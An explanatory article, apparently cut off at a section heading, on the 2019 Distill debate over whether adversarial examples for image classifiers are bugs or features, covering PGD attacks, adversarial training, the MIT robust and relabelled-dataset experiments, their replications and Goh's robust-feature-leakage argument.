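# The 2019 Distill discussion of whether adversarial examples are bugs or features

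## What was the discussion about, and who took part?

The 2019 Distill discussion was a published exchange among twelve machine learning researchers about why image classifiers are so easy to fool with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. On 6 May 2019, six researchers at MIT proposed a new explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). They argued that classifiers are vulnerable because these models use patterns that predict the correct label well but that people cannot perceive. Three months later Distill, an online machine learning journal, published six comments on that claim, along with the authors' replies.

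### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers, and returns a label. The paper's main experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each of ten classes, such as dog, cat, frog and plane. The class with the highest score is the model's answer.

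A loss function measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Standard training adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to lower the average loss over many thousands of labelled pictures. This procedure rewards only correct labels, which is important to the argument. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures they kept out of training.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a model that labels new photographs well can change its answer when the pixel values shift by an amount nobody can see. They called these altered images adversarial examples. To make them, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a label they had chosen, and for every network they studied they could find one that was hard to see. AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled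 every altered photograph in one set an ostrich. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still left accuracy at 51%, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that many of the altered images fooled other networks, even networks trained on a separate set of pictures. When an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, this is called attack transfer. The finding was hard to reconcile with the view that the errors were accidents of a single training run.

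The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make to an image. Without a limit, the attack could replace the image with a photograph of a cat. Two measures of the change are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which measures their overall size. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, this is about 0.009 each, a little over two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, one of the six comments, uses an L2 budget of 2.5, five times as large, so percentages from the two works are not directly comparable.

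The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Suppose the attacker has a picture of a dog and wants the label "cat".

1. The attacker starts from the original picture and computes, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it slightly would make the model's loss for the label "cat" go up or down, and how steeply. This list of slopes is the gradient.
2. All the numbers then move a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so that "cat" becomes a better fit.
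3. If the total change now exceeds the budget, the attacker replaces the picture with the nearest one inside the budget. This is the projection.
4. The attacker goes back to the gradient, computes it afresh for the altered picture, and repeats the cycle a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t - \alpha \nabla_x L(x_t, \text{cat})\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $L$ the loss for the label "cat", $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the pixel values, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ the projection back into the budget. (In practice the attack usually rescales the gradient so that every step has the same length.) Ilyas and colleagues took 100 such steps for each image when they built the data for their best-known experiment. The result is a picture that a person still sees as a dog and the model classes as a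 cat.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the usual yardstick. They restarted the attack from many random points near the same image and kept arriving at almost the same loss, which suggested to them that no other attack based on gradients would do much better. They also put the attack inside the training procedure. Standard training minimises the loss on the pictures as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows:

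$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ and $y$ for a picture and its correct label, $\delta$ for a permitted change to the picture, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which now raises the loss on the correct label as much as possible. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of that loss.

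In tests by Ilyas and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier with standard training correctly labelled 95.25% of ordinary test pictures, 4.49% under an attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, and none at 0.5. An adversarially trained classifier correctly labelled 90.83% of ordinary pictures, and 82.48% and 70.90% under the same two attacks. Adversarial training therefore gave partial protection but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by over four percentage points. Researchers are still looking for the underlying cause. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) again starts from pairs of pictures that look identical to the eye but get different labels.

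### What people thought before May 2019

One family of explanations blamed overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit accidents of its training pictures that do not hold for new ones. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) described how overfitting could tilt the boundary between two classes along directions in which the training pictures hardly vary. The tilt makes little difference to how ordinary pictures are classified, but it leaves the boundary so close to them that a small change in the right direction moves a picture across it. Tanay and Griffin worked this out for linear models and offered it as a hypothesis for deep networks. If it held there, they thought, a suitable form of regularisation (a penalty during training that discourages overfitting) might remove the problem.

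Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already rejected overfitting as the main cause and attributed adversarial examples to linearity instead. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by ε in the direction that raises the total, and the weights have average size $m$, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, a shift of 0.01 in each and weights of average size 1, the total rises by about 31. Random noise has no such effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not linear, but engineers design them to behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that this was enough to explain the weakness.

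A third argument came from geometry. For certain distributions of data in spaces with thousands of dimensions, any boundary between two classes must pass close to a large share of the points. Almost every picture would then be close to one that the classifier gets wrong, even if the classifier's error rate is small.

These accounts conflict, and they do not all imply the same remedy. Overfitting would be addressed with more data or better regularisation, and excess linearity with different kinds of network and better training methods. The geometric argument in its strictest form leaves no remedy, since it applies to every classifier, but Ilyas and colleagues replied that people do manage to train fairly robust ones. The accounts shared the assumption that adversarial perturbations are meaningless, in that they exploit a quirk of the model or of the space and are unrelated to what makes an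 image a picture of a cat. On that assumption, it was natural to treat making models robust as a repair separate from improving their accuracy, and to hope that better models would need less of this repair.

### World 1 and World 2

The MIT authors described the alternatives as two worlds. Nakkiran's comment presents the two worlds as the authors had communicated them to him. The MIT authors (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) also use them to restate their main point in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their joint reply to the comments.

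In World 1, the model is sensitive to directions (particular patterns of pixel changes) that are useless on natural images. Suppose some measurement of a picture carries no information about cats or dogs, but the trained model happens to give it a large weight. An attacker can get "cat" by making that measurement slightly positive, or "dog" by making it slightly negative. The perturbation exposes a bug, which in this debate meant a source of vulnerability that reflects a flaw in the trained model rather than a pattern useful on new data.

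In World 2, the attack reverses signals that help the model classify images. The faint pattern that makes the model label the dog a "cat" resembles something that occurs more often in photographs of cats. People do not notice it, but the model relies on it whenever it labels a new cat correctly. The authors summarize the difference between the two worlds as sensitivity versus reliance.

World 1 would be good news, as Engstrom and colleagues put it, because robustness might then only require building better, "bug-free" models. In World 2, the signals that help a model generalise well can also make it vulnerable, so nobody can fix the weakness without changing which signals the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues built their central experiment on another difference between the worlds. If perturbations towards "cat" contain something true about cats, a second model should be able to learn from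 them, whereas in World 1 it should learn nothing that helps on real photographs. Logically, both pictures could be right about different perturbations, or about different parts of the same one.

In *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a talk on the paper, Mądry, one of its authors, makes World 2 seem less strange. People know what dogs are, so it looks absurd to them that a dog plus a "meaningless perturbation" equals a cat. His slides then replace the two labels with the invented words "tap" and "toc" to show the task as it is for the model. A learner with no prior idea of what a tap is has no reason to prefer ears and tails over any other pattern that sorts taps from tocs equally well.

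### The paper's definitions

Ilyas and colleagues express this idea mathematically. They take the simplest case, with two classes, and write the label $y$ as +1 or −1, say +1 for cat and −1 for dog. A feature is any function $f$ that takes a picture $x$ and returns a real number. It might measure how furry the animal looks, or something people have no word for. The researchers shift and scale every feature so that its average over the data is zero and its variance is one, which lets them compare features.

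A feature is useful if it goes along with the correct label on ordinary data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and their labels. The number ρ (rho), which must be above zero, is a lower bound on how useful the feature is. With this scaling, the average cannot exceed 1.

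A useful feature is robust if it stays correlated with the label under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make to the picture $x$, for example all those with an L2 size of at most 0.5. The symbol inf (infimum) means the lowest value of $y \cdot f$ over all those changes, so the attacker does as much damage as possible to each picture separately. The number γ (gamma), again above zero, is the correlation that remains after the attack.

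A non-robust feature is useful by the first formula but fails the second, because such a perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. In a made-up example, one feature is +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1. Its usefulness is 1 and its worst-case value is 0.9, so it is robust. Another feature has a usefulness of only 0.3, and an attack can shift it by 0.8 on any picture, so its worst-case value is −0.5. It helps a little on ordinary photographs but points to the wrong animal under attack.

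In this scheme, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses its answer by the sign of the total. Standard training distinguishes the two made-up features only by how useful they are, so it also uses the second, less useful one for a little extra accuracy. Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss, where the second feature does harm, and so reduces that feature's weight. An adversarially trained model should therefore lose some ordinary accuracy. The drop from 95% to 91% is consistent with this, though a defence that only made the model less sensitive overall could cause a similar drop.

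Human perception enters the two formulas only through the choice of $\Delta$, when researchers pick a budget small enough that people don't notice the changes. The same feature can be robust under one budget and non-robust under a larger one. Several commenters question how much the definition captures.

### How Distill ran the exchange

Distill had wanted to try a discussion article for several years. Ferenc Huszár, a researcher who writes discussions of papers on his blog, suggested it, and Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised it. Olah edited the comments and guided the discussion, and Schubert put the responses into their published form. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the editors hoped an organised forum would encourage researchers to put real effort into other people's work. Outside checks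 are also useful in this field because anyone who studies adversarial examples has to play both attacker and defender, and even a careful researcher can accidentally use a weak attack and so overrate a defence.

The editors noticed some of the respondents because they were already working on the paper's results, and approached others as experts in the subject. Some respondents spent weeks on new experiments. The MIT authors could read and answer the comments before publication, and they ran their own experiments in response. Distill published the whole exchange on 6 August 2019, with the authors' answer attached to each comment. Ilyas and colleagues also published the paper at NeurIPS 2019, one of the main machine learning conferences, and a revised version cites points that Goh and Nakkiran raised.

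Six people wrote the six comments, since two of them shared one and another wrote two:

- Justin Gilmer of Google Brain and Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley, in *Adversarial Example Researchers Need to Expand What is Meant by "Robustness"*, treat the paper's claim as a special case of models using superficial correlations.
- Gabriel Goh of OpenAI considers a rival mechanism in his first comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019): attacks might write faint traces of robust features into the images, and a new model could learn from those.
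- His second, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), looks at what such features might be in linear models, where one can inspect them directly.
- Reiichiro Nakano, in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, compares robust and ordinary models at repainting one picture in the style of another.
- Preetum Nakkiran of OpenAI and Harvard tries to construct adversarial examples that fool a model without carrying anything a new model could use.
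- Eric Wallace of the Allen Institute for AI, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trains models on other kinds of wrongly labelled pictures and sets the paper's experiment beside them.

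## What did the original experiments find, and did they replicate?

A deep network computes thousands of features, most of them without names, so Ilyas and colleagues could not sort a classifier's features by inspecting them. Instead, they made four altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained a new network on each with standard training, and measured how well each network labelled the original test photographs. Two versions contain rebuilt pictures, which should have only the features that one model uses. The other two contain ordinary photographs with small adversarial perturbations and new labels, nearly all of which look wrong to a person.

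### The rebuilt pictures

The robust dataset ($D_R$) should contain only the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Nobody can delete a feature directly from a photograph, so the method works through the model's second-to-last layer. For each picture, this layer outputs a list of numbers, which the paper treats as the model's features. The list has about two thousand numbers in ResNet-50, the common fifty-layer image classifier used in these experiments. The final layer only computes weighted sums of these numbers to score the classes.

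1. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture, say a frog, they drew a second training picture at random, without regard to its class. Suppose it was a truck.
3. They changed the truck in small steps until the model's penultimate-layer numbers for it came close to the numbers for the frog. They took 1,000 steps of L2 length 0.1 for each picture, and kept every pixel value between 0 and 1 so that the result was still a valid image.
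4. They labelled the result "frog" and put it in the new training set.

Step 3 approximately solves

$$\min_{x_r} \; \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

where $x$ is the frog, $x_r$ the rebuilt picture and $g$ the function that turns a picture into its penultimate-layer numbers. The search for $x_r$ begins at the truck.

This works as a filter because the search starts from an unrelated picture. If it started from the frog itself, the numbers would already match and every feature of the frog would stay in the picture, robust or not. With a random start, whatever the search leaves unchanged has no connection with the label "frog". Features left over from trucks, cats and planes appear equally often under every label, so learning them doesn't help a new network predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues state that this assumes the search does not disturb the features it isn't aimed at, which they had no way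 to check for every feature.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard model in step 1, which gave the rebuilt non-robust dataset ($D_{NR}$). The robust images come to look like their labels, but in the control the truck labeled "frog" still looks like a truck, so to a person the control dataset seems full of mistakes.

The table gives each network's accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, first without an attack and then under PGD at two L2 budgets.

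| Training data | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The third row would surprise anyone who thinks robustness depends on the training method. That network had standard training, with no adversarial examples, yet it correctly labelled 48.2% of the test pictures at a budget of 0.25, against 4.5% for the ordinary classifier. The improvement is a little over half of what adversarial training achieves at that budget, and under a third at 0.5. The control network gained no robustness, so the rebuilding procedure produces robustness only if the source model is robust.

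To check that a weak attack had not inflated the measured accuracy, the researchers ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried Carlini and Wagner's loss function with 1,000 steps. Accuracy at a budget of 0.25 never fell by more than two percentage points and levelled off at about 48%.

They also asked why the new network was so much less robust than the model behind its training data. Under the same attack, the new network was 77.33% accurate on the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt pictures it had not seen, and 48.27% on ordinary test photographs. So part of the lost robustness comes from failing to generalise from training pictures to new ones, and part comes from the difference between rebuilt pictures and real photographs.

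The choice of starting picture affected the robust dataset less than its control. When the search started from random noise and ran for 10,000 steps, the robust dataset gave nearly the same accuracy as before (84.10% without an attack and 48.27% under an attack of size 0.25). The control's accuracy without an attack fell from 87.68% to 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the pictures made from noise were too unlike real photographs for what the new network learned from them to carry over.

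A network trained on images such as trucks labeled "frog" still labeled 87.68% of real photographs correctly. Engstrom and colleagues, replying to the comments, say this dataset perfectly illustrates how a model can do well without any information people would find meaningful. That may be too strong. The starting pictures have no relation to the labels, so even a faint trace of visible frog in the rebuilt truck would help a new network somewhat, and nothing in the data would contradict it. The shifted-label dataset described below is less open to this objection.

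The researchers got the same results with networks whose designs differed from the source model's. This rules out a simpler explanation, that the rebuilt pictures encoded the source model's parameters and the new network copied them, because those parameters would not fit a network of a different design.

### The relabelled pictures

For the other two datasets, the researchers attacked each photograph and then gave it the label that the attack was aiming for.

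1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 by standard training.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class. In the random-label dataset ($D_{rand}$) they drew it at random from all ten classes. In the shifted-label dataset ($D_{det}$, for "deterministic") they took the next class in a fixed order, so that the target for every dog was "frog", the target for every frog was "horse", and the last class, "truck", wrapped round to the first, "plane".
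3. They ran targeted PGD against the model from step 1 until it favoured the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of length 0.1.
4. They replaced the true label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on untouched photographs with their true labels.

The random draw in step 2 includes the true class, so about one in ten pictures in the random-label dataset keeps its correct label. This is deliberate, because an even draw over all the classes makes the visible content uninformative about the label, at least before the attack. If the draw excluded the true class, a visible dog would be evidence against the label "dog".

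The shifted-label dataset is a harsher test. A person who studied it would quickly notice that every training picture that looks like a dog is labeled "frog", every one that looks like a frog is labeled "horse", and so on. A network that learned only this rule would get every ordinary test photograph wrong, while random guessing would get one in ten right.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly after training on the random-label dataset, and 43.7% after training on the shifted-label dataset. A network trained on the original photographs reached 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained real information about the classes, because learning from the visible content of the shifted-label dataset would have led the network to the wrong labels. World 2 predicts this result and World 1 does not.

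The researchers repeated the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. Accuracy was 96.6% after training on the original photographs, 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels. These figures are higher than those for CIFAR-10, but the groups are very uneven, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes included. If the test photographs keep that proportion, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, so 64.4% is much less impressive than it would be if the baseline were one in nine. It still conflicts with the visible rule, under which a dog should be labelled "cat". The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because its classes are equal in size.

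Researchers normally choose the learning rate and other training settings by checking accuracy on held-back data. Here the held-back data had the same strange labels as the training data, so accuracy on it was no guide to accuracy on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training, not the best value along the way. Still, they had searched over several settings, and the CIFAR-10 test set had been in use for a decade, so some tuning to that set was possible. As a safeguard, they tested the same networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had built for the same ten classes. The network trained on the random-label dataset scored 55% and the one trained on the shifted-label dataset scored 44%. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict, so tuning to the CIFAR-10 test photographs cannot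 explain the result.

A further experiment connected these results with how attacks transfer between networks. The researchers trained five network designs on the shifted-label dataset, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. They then trained the same five designs on ordinary photographs and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. Designs that had learned more from the shifted-label dataset were also fooled more often. This would be expected if both results depend on how much a design picks up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. However, the trend rests on only five designs, and some of them could be more similar to a ResNet-50 in other ways.

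### Did the new network follow the visible content or the perturbation?

The network scored 43.7%, so it mislabeled more than half of the test photographs, and its wrong labels matter because they can show which features it relied on. In the shifted-label dataset, pictures that visibly show frogs have the label "horse", while pictures with the non-robust features of frogs, a faint pattern that a standard model associates with them, have the label "frog". An ordinary photograph of a frog has both the visible shape and the faint pattern. The network would label it "horse" if it relied on the shape and "frog" if it relied on the pattern.

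In Appendix D.6 of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues compared one network's predictions on the test photographs with both the true labels and labels shifted by one class. The predictions matched the true labels on 43.7% of the photographs, the shifted labels on 16.2%, and neither on the remaining 40% or so. So when the two cues conflicted, this network's predictions matched the perturbation's cue nearly three times as often as the visible one.

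The appendix also contains a control that changed only the source of the perturbations, using an adversarially trained model instead. The new network's predictions then matched the true labels on only 5.8% of photographs and the shifted labels on 65.5%, so it had learned the visible rule. This makes sense because a perturbation of size 0.5 seldom changes an adversarially trained model's prediction and so adds little of the target class to the picture. The control also shows that the perturbations must come from a model that uses non-robust features to give the 43.7%, since changing the labels and adding just any small perturbation does not produce it.

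With random labels and the same adversarially trained source, accuracy was 25.2%, well below the 63.3% from a standard source but clearly above chance. This was the first sign that perturbations can also add a little of a class's visible features to an image. Goh tests that possibility in a comment on robust feature leakage.

Based on the appendix, Engstrom and colleagues claim that the shifted-label dataset shows both that non-robust features are enough for a network to generalise and that networks can prefer them to robust features "in natural settings". The 43.7% accuracy supports the first claim, since it is far above both chance and the 0% that a network following the visible rule would score. The second claim depends on the gap between 43.7% and 16.2%, which turned out to be much less stable.

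### The 2019 replications

According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review, all the reviewers agreed early in the process that the paper had merit and was original. But reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and the first published attempts to rerun this paper's experiments appeared in the Distill discussion.

Goh and Nakkiran each wrote their own code for the two relabelled datasets. Goh reproduced both datasets with L2 attacks, and Nakkiran reproduced the shifted-label dataset with both L2 and L-infinity attacks. Engstrom and colleagues note in their overview of the exchange that both men were sceptical at first. Nakkiran stressed that the effect was easy to produce and persisted through many changes to the settings. None of the commenters reported a failed attempt. The MIT group had helped by releasing its code, models and datasets.

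Nakkiran also trained networks on the released robust dataset and found that they seemed to have some real robustness. This is a weaker check than the others because it shows that the MIT group's images have the effect, but not that another group could build such images from scratch.

Nakkiran's comment gives figures for his replication of the shifted-label experiment. He scored his networks against both true and shifted labels, as Appendix D.6 does. His attacks used larger budgets and fewer steps, with an L2 budget of 2.5 or an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and 10 steps in each case. He also used ResNet-18 instead of the larger ResNet-50.

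| Experiment | Source of the perturbations | Agreement with true labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget 0.5 | Standard model | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 budget 0.5 | Adversarially trained model | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, L2 budget 2.5 | Standard model | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L-infinity budget 8/255 | Standard model | 23.7% | 40.4% |

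In the L2 run, the new network still relied on the perturbation slightly more than on the visible content, so it predicted the true labels slightly more often than the shifted ones. In the L-infinity run, it relied more on the visible content, predicting the shifted labels on 40.4% of the photographs and the true ones on 23.7%. Nakkiran used the ordinary attack for these runs, not the special perturbations he designed for the main part of his comment.

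The claim that non-robust features are useful still holds. Even 23.7% is more than twice the chance rate, and the network reached it while mostly learning a rule that gives wrong answers on real photographs. But networks do not always prefer such features. Whether the new network follows the perturbation or the visible content depends on which attack made the training data, and probably also on the network and the number of steps.

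The size of the perturbation does not explain the reversal. An L-infinity change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values has an L2 size of about 1.7, which lies between the two L2 budgets in the table, and the true labels scored higher in both of those runs. The L-infinity attack also worked on the source model, fooling it on 99.6% of pictures. But it was less effective on a newly trained network, where Nakkiran found that it produced the intended label 52.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the L2 attack. Perhaps L-infinity perturbations contain less of what different networks have in common, so a new network can learn less from them.

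In the MIT group's reply to Nakkiran, Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a little non-robust signal to the images, the new network would still mainly follow their visible content. They cite Appendix D.6 as evidence that it does not. By the same reasoning, Nakkiran's L-infinity run looks like a case where PGD added little of this signal, which is awkward for their own argument. They do not discuss that row of his results.

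It is also doubtful whether any of these percentages are good evidence of which features a network favors in normal training. The attack makes the target class's pattern as strong as the budget allows, and the labels match that pattern instead of the visible content. In an unaltered photograph of a frog, both the pattern and the visible content indicate a frog, so a network can use both.

### Later repeats

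The relabelled experiment has held up well on CIFAR-10. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, rebuilt all four datasets from CIFAR-10 and trained new ResNet-50 networks on them. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was 62.0% for the random-label dataset, almost the same as the original 63.3%, and 81.5% for the rebuilt non-robust dataset. The shifted-label dataset gave 33.4%, ten points below the original 43.7% but close to Nakkiran's 33.2%. The original result is the highest of the four published figures for the shifted-label experiment, and the lowest, 23.7%, is still well above chance.

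The robust dataset has replicated less well. In the same replication, a network trained on it scored 84.5% on ordinary pictures and 42.2% under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 3/255, clearly better than the 3.7% for standard training. But its accuracy fell to 9.3% at 5/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network still scored 61.6%. Training on the robust dataset therefore gives real robustness to very small perturbations, but almost none at a size where adversarial training still helps.

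The closest thing to a failed replication also concerns this dataset. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained networks on robust-feature datasets and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, because PGD can overestimate robustness. If a network gives one class an overwhelmingly high score, its loss becomes almost flat and the gradient shrinks towards zero, so PGD can miss an adversarial example that is close by. When they ran AutoAttack's attacks one at a time, accuracy was high under the one that uses the ordinary loss and low under the rest, which they called "fake robustness". On a dataset made from an L-infinity-robust model, at an L2 budget of about 0.25, a simple network kept 4.9% accuracy and AlexNet 6.0%, compared with the MIT figure of 48.2% at the same budget.

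Several things besides a false result could explain so large a gap. The networks were smaller, and the source model had been trained to resist a different type of attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues noticed that the earlier tests had also not used data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping and shifting training images so that the network sees more variety. They trained a ResNet-18 on an L2 robust dataset with and without it. Under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5, the network's accuracy was 8.2% without augmentation and 19.5% with flips and shifts. The second figure is close to the 21.85% that the MIT group had measured with PGD at that budget. The MIT group's original check with the Carlini–Wagner loss also counts against fake robustness in its own network, because that loss compares the raw class scores and does not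 go flat in the same way.

On balance, the MIT group's result for the robust dataset holds under the conditions they reported, but it depends on data augmentation and fades quickly as the perturbation budget grows. Li and colleagues conclude that robust features in the data may not be enough to produce a robust model, and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model.

Crawford and colleagues offer a different account of the missing robustness. They took the adversarial examples that fooled the network trained on the robust dataset at 8/255 and ran them through four other networks trained the same way from different random starts. Over 90% of these examples also clearly changed the other networks' outputs. An accidental flaw in one network should not affect the others like this, so they inferred that the attacks used non-robust features that all the networks had learned. They also used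 the first network as the source model in the rebuilding procedure. If it had learned only robust features, the new pictures should have looked like their labels. Instead they mostly looked like their starting pictures, as in the MIT group's non-robust control. The network had apparently found non-robust features in data that were supposed to be free of them. This fits the 2019 view that such features make models vulnerable, but it weakens the idea that rebuilding the pictures had filtered them out.

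Two other studies extended the experiments to new kinds of learning. In one, Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help networks that learn without labels. They trained networks on rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies of a picture belong together. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to the outputs and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on the original photographs. The robust dataset gave 79% of the original accuracy and the non-robust dataset only 43%. The worst result for the non-robust dataset across the four training methods they tried was 31%. Supervised training on the non-robust pictures, which the MIT group had tested, again worked well.

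The specialisation went in both directions. When Li and colleagues generated non-robust images from a contrastive model, starting from noise, another contrastive model reached 60.0% accuracy with them, while a supervised model reached 18.7%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a way of learning and not "real" features. The results do not contradict the 2019 paper, which defines a feature as useful if it correlates with a label, but they narrow its claim, because the patterns that are useful to a classifier are mostly not useful to networks with a different training goal.

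The one clearly negative result comes from a task very different from CIFAR-10. In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied detectors that decide whether a picture shows a drone. They took three small networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze them, and trained only a classifier on top. Then they repeated the random-label experiment with the two labels "drone" and "not a drone", and tested the new detectors separately on held-out perturbed pictures and on original photographs.

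With the strongest attack, the new detectors based on two of the networks were nearly perfect on the perturbed pictures and no better than chance on the originals. They had learned a pattern that the attack reliably produces but that does not help detect real drones, as expected in World 1. The third network, EfficientNetB0, was at chance on both. Neither a network's size nor its resistance to attack predicted whether its non-robust features would be useful.

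However, the attacks in this study were far larger than is usual in this debate. An L2 budget of 0.25 had no effect on the drone detectors, so Lau and colleagues used L-infinity budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, which let every pixel value change by a quarter or half of the full brightness range. People can see changes of that size. Nakkiran's L-infinity budget, by comparison, was about 0.03. When Lau and colleagues weakened the attack, the new detectors did better on the original photographs, though generally still far worse than detectors trained on unaltered ones. The study shows that the CIFAR-10 result can't be assumed to hold for every model and task, but it is a weak test of perturbations that people cannot see.

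## Could the models have learned from faint visible cues?

In the random-label dataset, non-robust features were supposed to be the only useful connection between a picture and its new label. Goh suspected that faint traces of ordinary visible features also connected them. A standard classifier uses ordinary features of cats, such as ear shape or fur texture, as well as non-robust ones, so an attack designed to raise the score for "cat" will alter both kinds. The altered dog may therefore have fur that is very slightly more like a cat's. Nobody would see this in a single picture, but a network trained on thousands of pictures labelled "cat" could learn the average difference. Goh called this robust feature leakage.

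If leakage explained the whole result, the experiment would be poor evidence that models use features people cannot perceive. The new network would have learned about fur and ears from traces too weak for a person to notice, then recognised real cats by their visible fur and ears.

### Why the labelling rule matters

In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues use a simple case with one feature, which is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If an attack can move the feature by at most 0.1, the feature is robust, because even the worst attack leaves it at 0.9 for cats and −0.9 for dogs. Each image then gets a new label, +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog", and the attack pushes the feature towards that label. Cats and dogs can each get either label, so there are four possible cases.

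| Picture shows | New label | Feature after the attack | Label times feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |

With random labels, all four cases are equally common. Before the attack, the products in the last column are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Their average, which is the feature's correlation with the new label, is 0. The attack raises it to 0.1. If the labels are always switched, only the two middle cases occur, and the attack moves the correlation from −1 to −0.9.

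A learner can easily find a correlation of 0.1 in CIFAR-10's 10,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, because an accidental correlation in a set that size would typically be about 0.01. The learner also only has to find which direction means "cat". Standard training would give the feature a small positive weight, and any positive weight is enough to label every ordinary cat and dog correctly, because in ordinary photographs the feature has its full strength of +1 or −1. So a very faint trace in the training data can, in principle, produce high accuracy on the test set. With switched labels the weight would be negative, and a classifier that used this feature would get every real photograph wrong.

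The same reasoning applies to the actual shifted-label dataset, which has ten classes. Suppose a feature is 1 on frogs and 0 on everything else, and the attack can again move it by up to 0.1. The feature is then at most 0.1 on the pictures labelled "frog", which are really dogs, and at least 0.9 on the pictures labelled "horse", which are really frogs. A network that learns from this feature will classify a real frog as a horse.

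### Goh's test

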